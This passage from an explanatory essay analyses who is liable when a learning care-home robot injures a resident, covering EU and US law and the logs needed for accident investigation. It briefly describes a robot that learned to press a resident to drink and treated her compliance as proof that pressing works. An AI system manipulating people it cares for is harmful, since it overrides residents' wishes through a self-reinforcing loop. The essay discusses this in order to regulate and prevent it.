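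If the habit came from a skill the robot downloaded with its maker's consent, the company that sold the skill is liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The resident can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. A robot maker can waive this right by contract if the supplier is a small software firm. If another care home's robot had shared the skill for free, there might be no commercial supplier, and the robot maker would probably have to pay everything.

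The directive does not make the care home liable just for using the robot. The home could still be at fault under national law, for example if it knew the robot learned by watching and never told the staff. A claim against the carer would be weaker, because she may not have known she was teaching the robot anything.

If the database lacked a rule, the database operator becomes a more likely defendant. When a product is meant to prevent damage, courts take into account its failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a runtime check sold separately seems comparable. It could be defective because it missed the danger, even though it did not open the door itself. Nobody can expect a database to cover everything, but knocking is so ordinary in a care home that leaving out a rule about it would be hard to excuse.

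Adding the missing rule after the accident would not by itself prove the earlier version defective, which is sensible because maintainers would otherwise have a reason to delay corrections. The operator also has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or its maker's instructions, for instance if the maker ordered a set of rules for empty hotel rooms.

If the check misread the scene, the error was in the map, not the rule, and the robot maker would be liable for its own mapping software. If a member of staff had typed the wrong label, the home might be at fault, but the maker could also be liable. Typing errors are foreseeable, and a robot that pushes open a door without checking for people behind it may be unsafe regardless of the label.

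A dispute over a definition is harder to settle. If the database defined "occupied" as movement within the last ten minutes and the resident had been sitting still, the robot maker could blame the definition and the database operator could blame the sensors. In *A Decision-Making Model for Ethical (Ro)bots*, Alaieri and Vellino suggest tracing responsibility to the stage of the decision that failed. Their model has ten stages, including collecting information, analysing it, generating alternatives and testing them against rules. For example, if a robot never considered an action that would have avoided an accident, responsibility may lie mainly with the module that generates alternatives.

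This method distinguishes a wrong map from a missing rule, but it works less well for a robot that learns. Alaieri and Vellino point out that such a robot's mistake may come from earlier experiences, so investigators also have to find out how those experiences influenced its choice. For example, a robot might not consider knocking because it had learned to leave out that option during months of rounds with hurried staff. Alaieri and Vellino suggest that engineers may have to limit this kind of learning until they can reliably explain what a robot has learned.

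The resident does not have to resolve these arguments. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and she shows that they are likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the system works. The companies can still try to rebut the presumption.

The robot maker has a better defence if the home refused an update. The maker is still responsible for a lack of safety updates when that lack is within its control, but the recitals treat an owner's failure to install a supplied update as beyond the maker's control. The maker could argue that the robot was safe when sold and became unsafe only because the home refused the new rule. If the robot had been unsafe at doors from the start, the refusal would count as a third party's omission, and the maker would still owe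 full compensation.

The home would then be the obvious target of a fault claim, especially if the update notes had described the danger. Its defence would be stronger if it had found that the update clashed with its fire rules and had asked the maintainers to fix it. In a private household, an owner who carelessly refused an update and was then hurt could receive less compensation or none. The owner's refusal would not reduce an injured visitor's compensation.

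### Safety law for robots that learn

Safety law affects compensation because a court must presume a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will set such requirements for machinery. It probably covers the care-home robot, but it excludes some appliances intended for domestic use, so a similar robot sold to families might fall outside it.

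The regulation's term for this kind of learning is "self-evolving behaviour". The control system of such a machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The system must also prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. These requirements nearly amount to requiring an enforcer for learned behaviour. But the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so they cover the door that hits the resident but not the intrusion on her privacy.

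Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour must go through special conformity assessment procedures before sale. An enforcer with fixed, explicit rules would not belong to that category, though it might belong to others. This gives manufacturers a modest reason not to use machine learning in the enforcer.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it so that most of those duties no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes most robots. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

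As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Developers of systems that learn after sale must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions. The care-home robot had such a loop when it pressed a resident to drink and then counted her acceptance as evidence that pressing works. The new machinery requirements must reflect these parts of the Act. Until those requirements apply, manufacturers need to follow only the machinery regulation's own rules on learning.

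Some robots may also come under the AI Act directly because of what they do. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, and the duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. The dressing robot's curtain rule depends on whether the user is "highly distressed", so a robot that judged this from the user's face or voice might have to meet the full requirements.

### The United States

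Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, so the result would vary by state. To prove a defective design, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The resident might have to show that the maker could have added a check on door openings at an acceptable cost. Once one company sold a robot with a working check, claimants against its competitors could use that robot as an example. The European directive has no such requirement, and under it a better product on the market does not by itself make another defective.

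American courts have also had to distinguish information from products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished the book from these charts on the grounds that charts are technical tools. A set of rules that a robot executes seems closer to a chart, while a published list of principles seems closer to the encyclopedia.

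### Incentives to check and to record

In a fault claim, a runtime check can be evidence of care, so a home that installed a recognised check, kept it up to date and acted on its warnings would be in a stronger position than one that did nothing. In a product liability claim, the maker's care is no defence, so the check helps the maker mainly by preventing accidents.

The log can also be evidence of fault. Suppose the check had flagged 14 unannounced entries in a month, and a carer had dismissed every warning. After the injury, the log would show that the home had been warned. The dismissals might have been reasonable, since most alarms can be false when violations are rare. But people reading the log after an accident will concentrate on the one correct alarm. In many American states, proof that a company consciously ignored a danger can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

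Companies might respond by making the check less sensitive or by recording less. The European Union's liability directive partly counters this by requiring courts to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds. That rule does not cover data that nobody recorded. Courts must also presume a defect if a robot lacks legally required means of logging, so the law has to specify what companies must record.

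The legal status of the database creates other unwelcome incentives. A robot maker might reduce its liability by leaving an interface open and only recommending a database, so that the database stayed outside its control. A database operator might reduce its liability by publishing only plain text and calling it information. Nobody would then be responsible for testing whether the rules worked with the robot's sensors.

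A shared database also gives each company someone else to blame. Joint liability protects the resident, because she can claim the full amount from any company liable for her injury, and no contract between the companies can reduce what she receives. The companies and their insurers will still argue about their shares, so their contracts should specify who tests each definition on each model of robot, and the log must be detailed enough to show whose part failed.

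### What the log has to contain

In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. Bremner and colleagues later built a version into their robot's ethical layer.

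A robot that uses a shared database also needs to log the version of the rules, the verdict, and any human decision to override a warning or refuse an update. For the accident at room 14, the four causes would leave these records.

| Cause | Rules in force | What the robot sensed or believed | Verdict | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad learning | latest version, with a knocking rule | occupied bedroom | plan approved | door opened with no knock |
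| Missing rule | latest version, no knocking rule | occupied bedroom | no rule applied | none |
| Misread scene | latest version, with a knocking rule | linen store | no rule applied | none |
| Refused update | earlier version, no knocking rule | occupied bedroom | no rule applied | manager declined the update |

The verdict alone would not distinguish the last three causes. A missing rule and a refused update differ only in the version number and the record of the refusal. For bad learning, investigators need a record of the robot's movements as well as its plan, and a record of whether the habit came from the staff or from a download. The log of a misread scene looks faultless because it correctly records a false belief. Only outside evidence, such as a camera image or the home's list of residents, would reveal the error.

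The machinery regulation requires some of these records. Machines must allow a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, and learning machines must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Whether a knocking rule counts as safety software is uncertain, since it protects privacy as well as preventing collisions. Both records exist "exclusively" to show national authorities that the machine complies with the regulation, so a court may have to decide whether an injured resident can obtain them.

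One year is too short in any case, because the resident has three years to sue from when she knows or should know about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. By the time she sues, a company that kept records only for the legal minimum period could have deleted the record of the robot's decision. Claims under the directive generally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, so it would be sensible to keep rule versions, verdicts and overrides for at least that long. These entries are short and cost little to store.

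Continuous recording in bedrooms would invade residents' privacy, so the robot could delete most images after a few days and keep only those from the minutes around a fall, an alarm or an override. The robot will not recognise every injury, so a complaint from a resident or visitor should also stop the deletion. Because the home and the robot maker are both potential defendants, an independent body should hold a signed copy of the log so that neither can alter it unnoticed.
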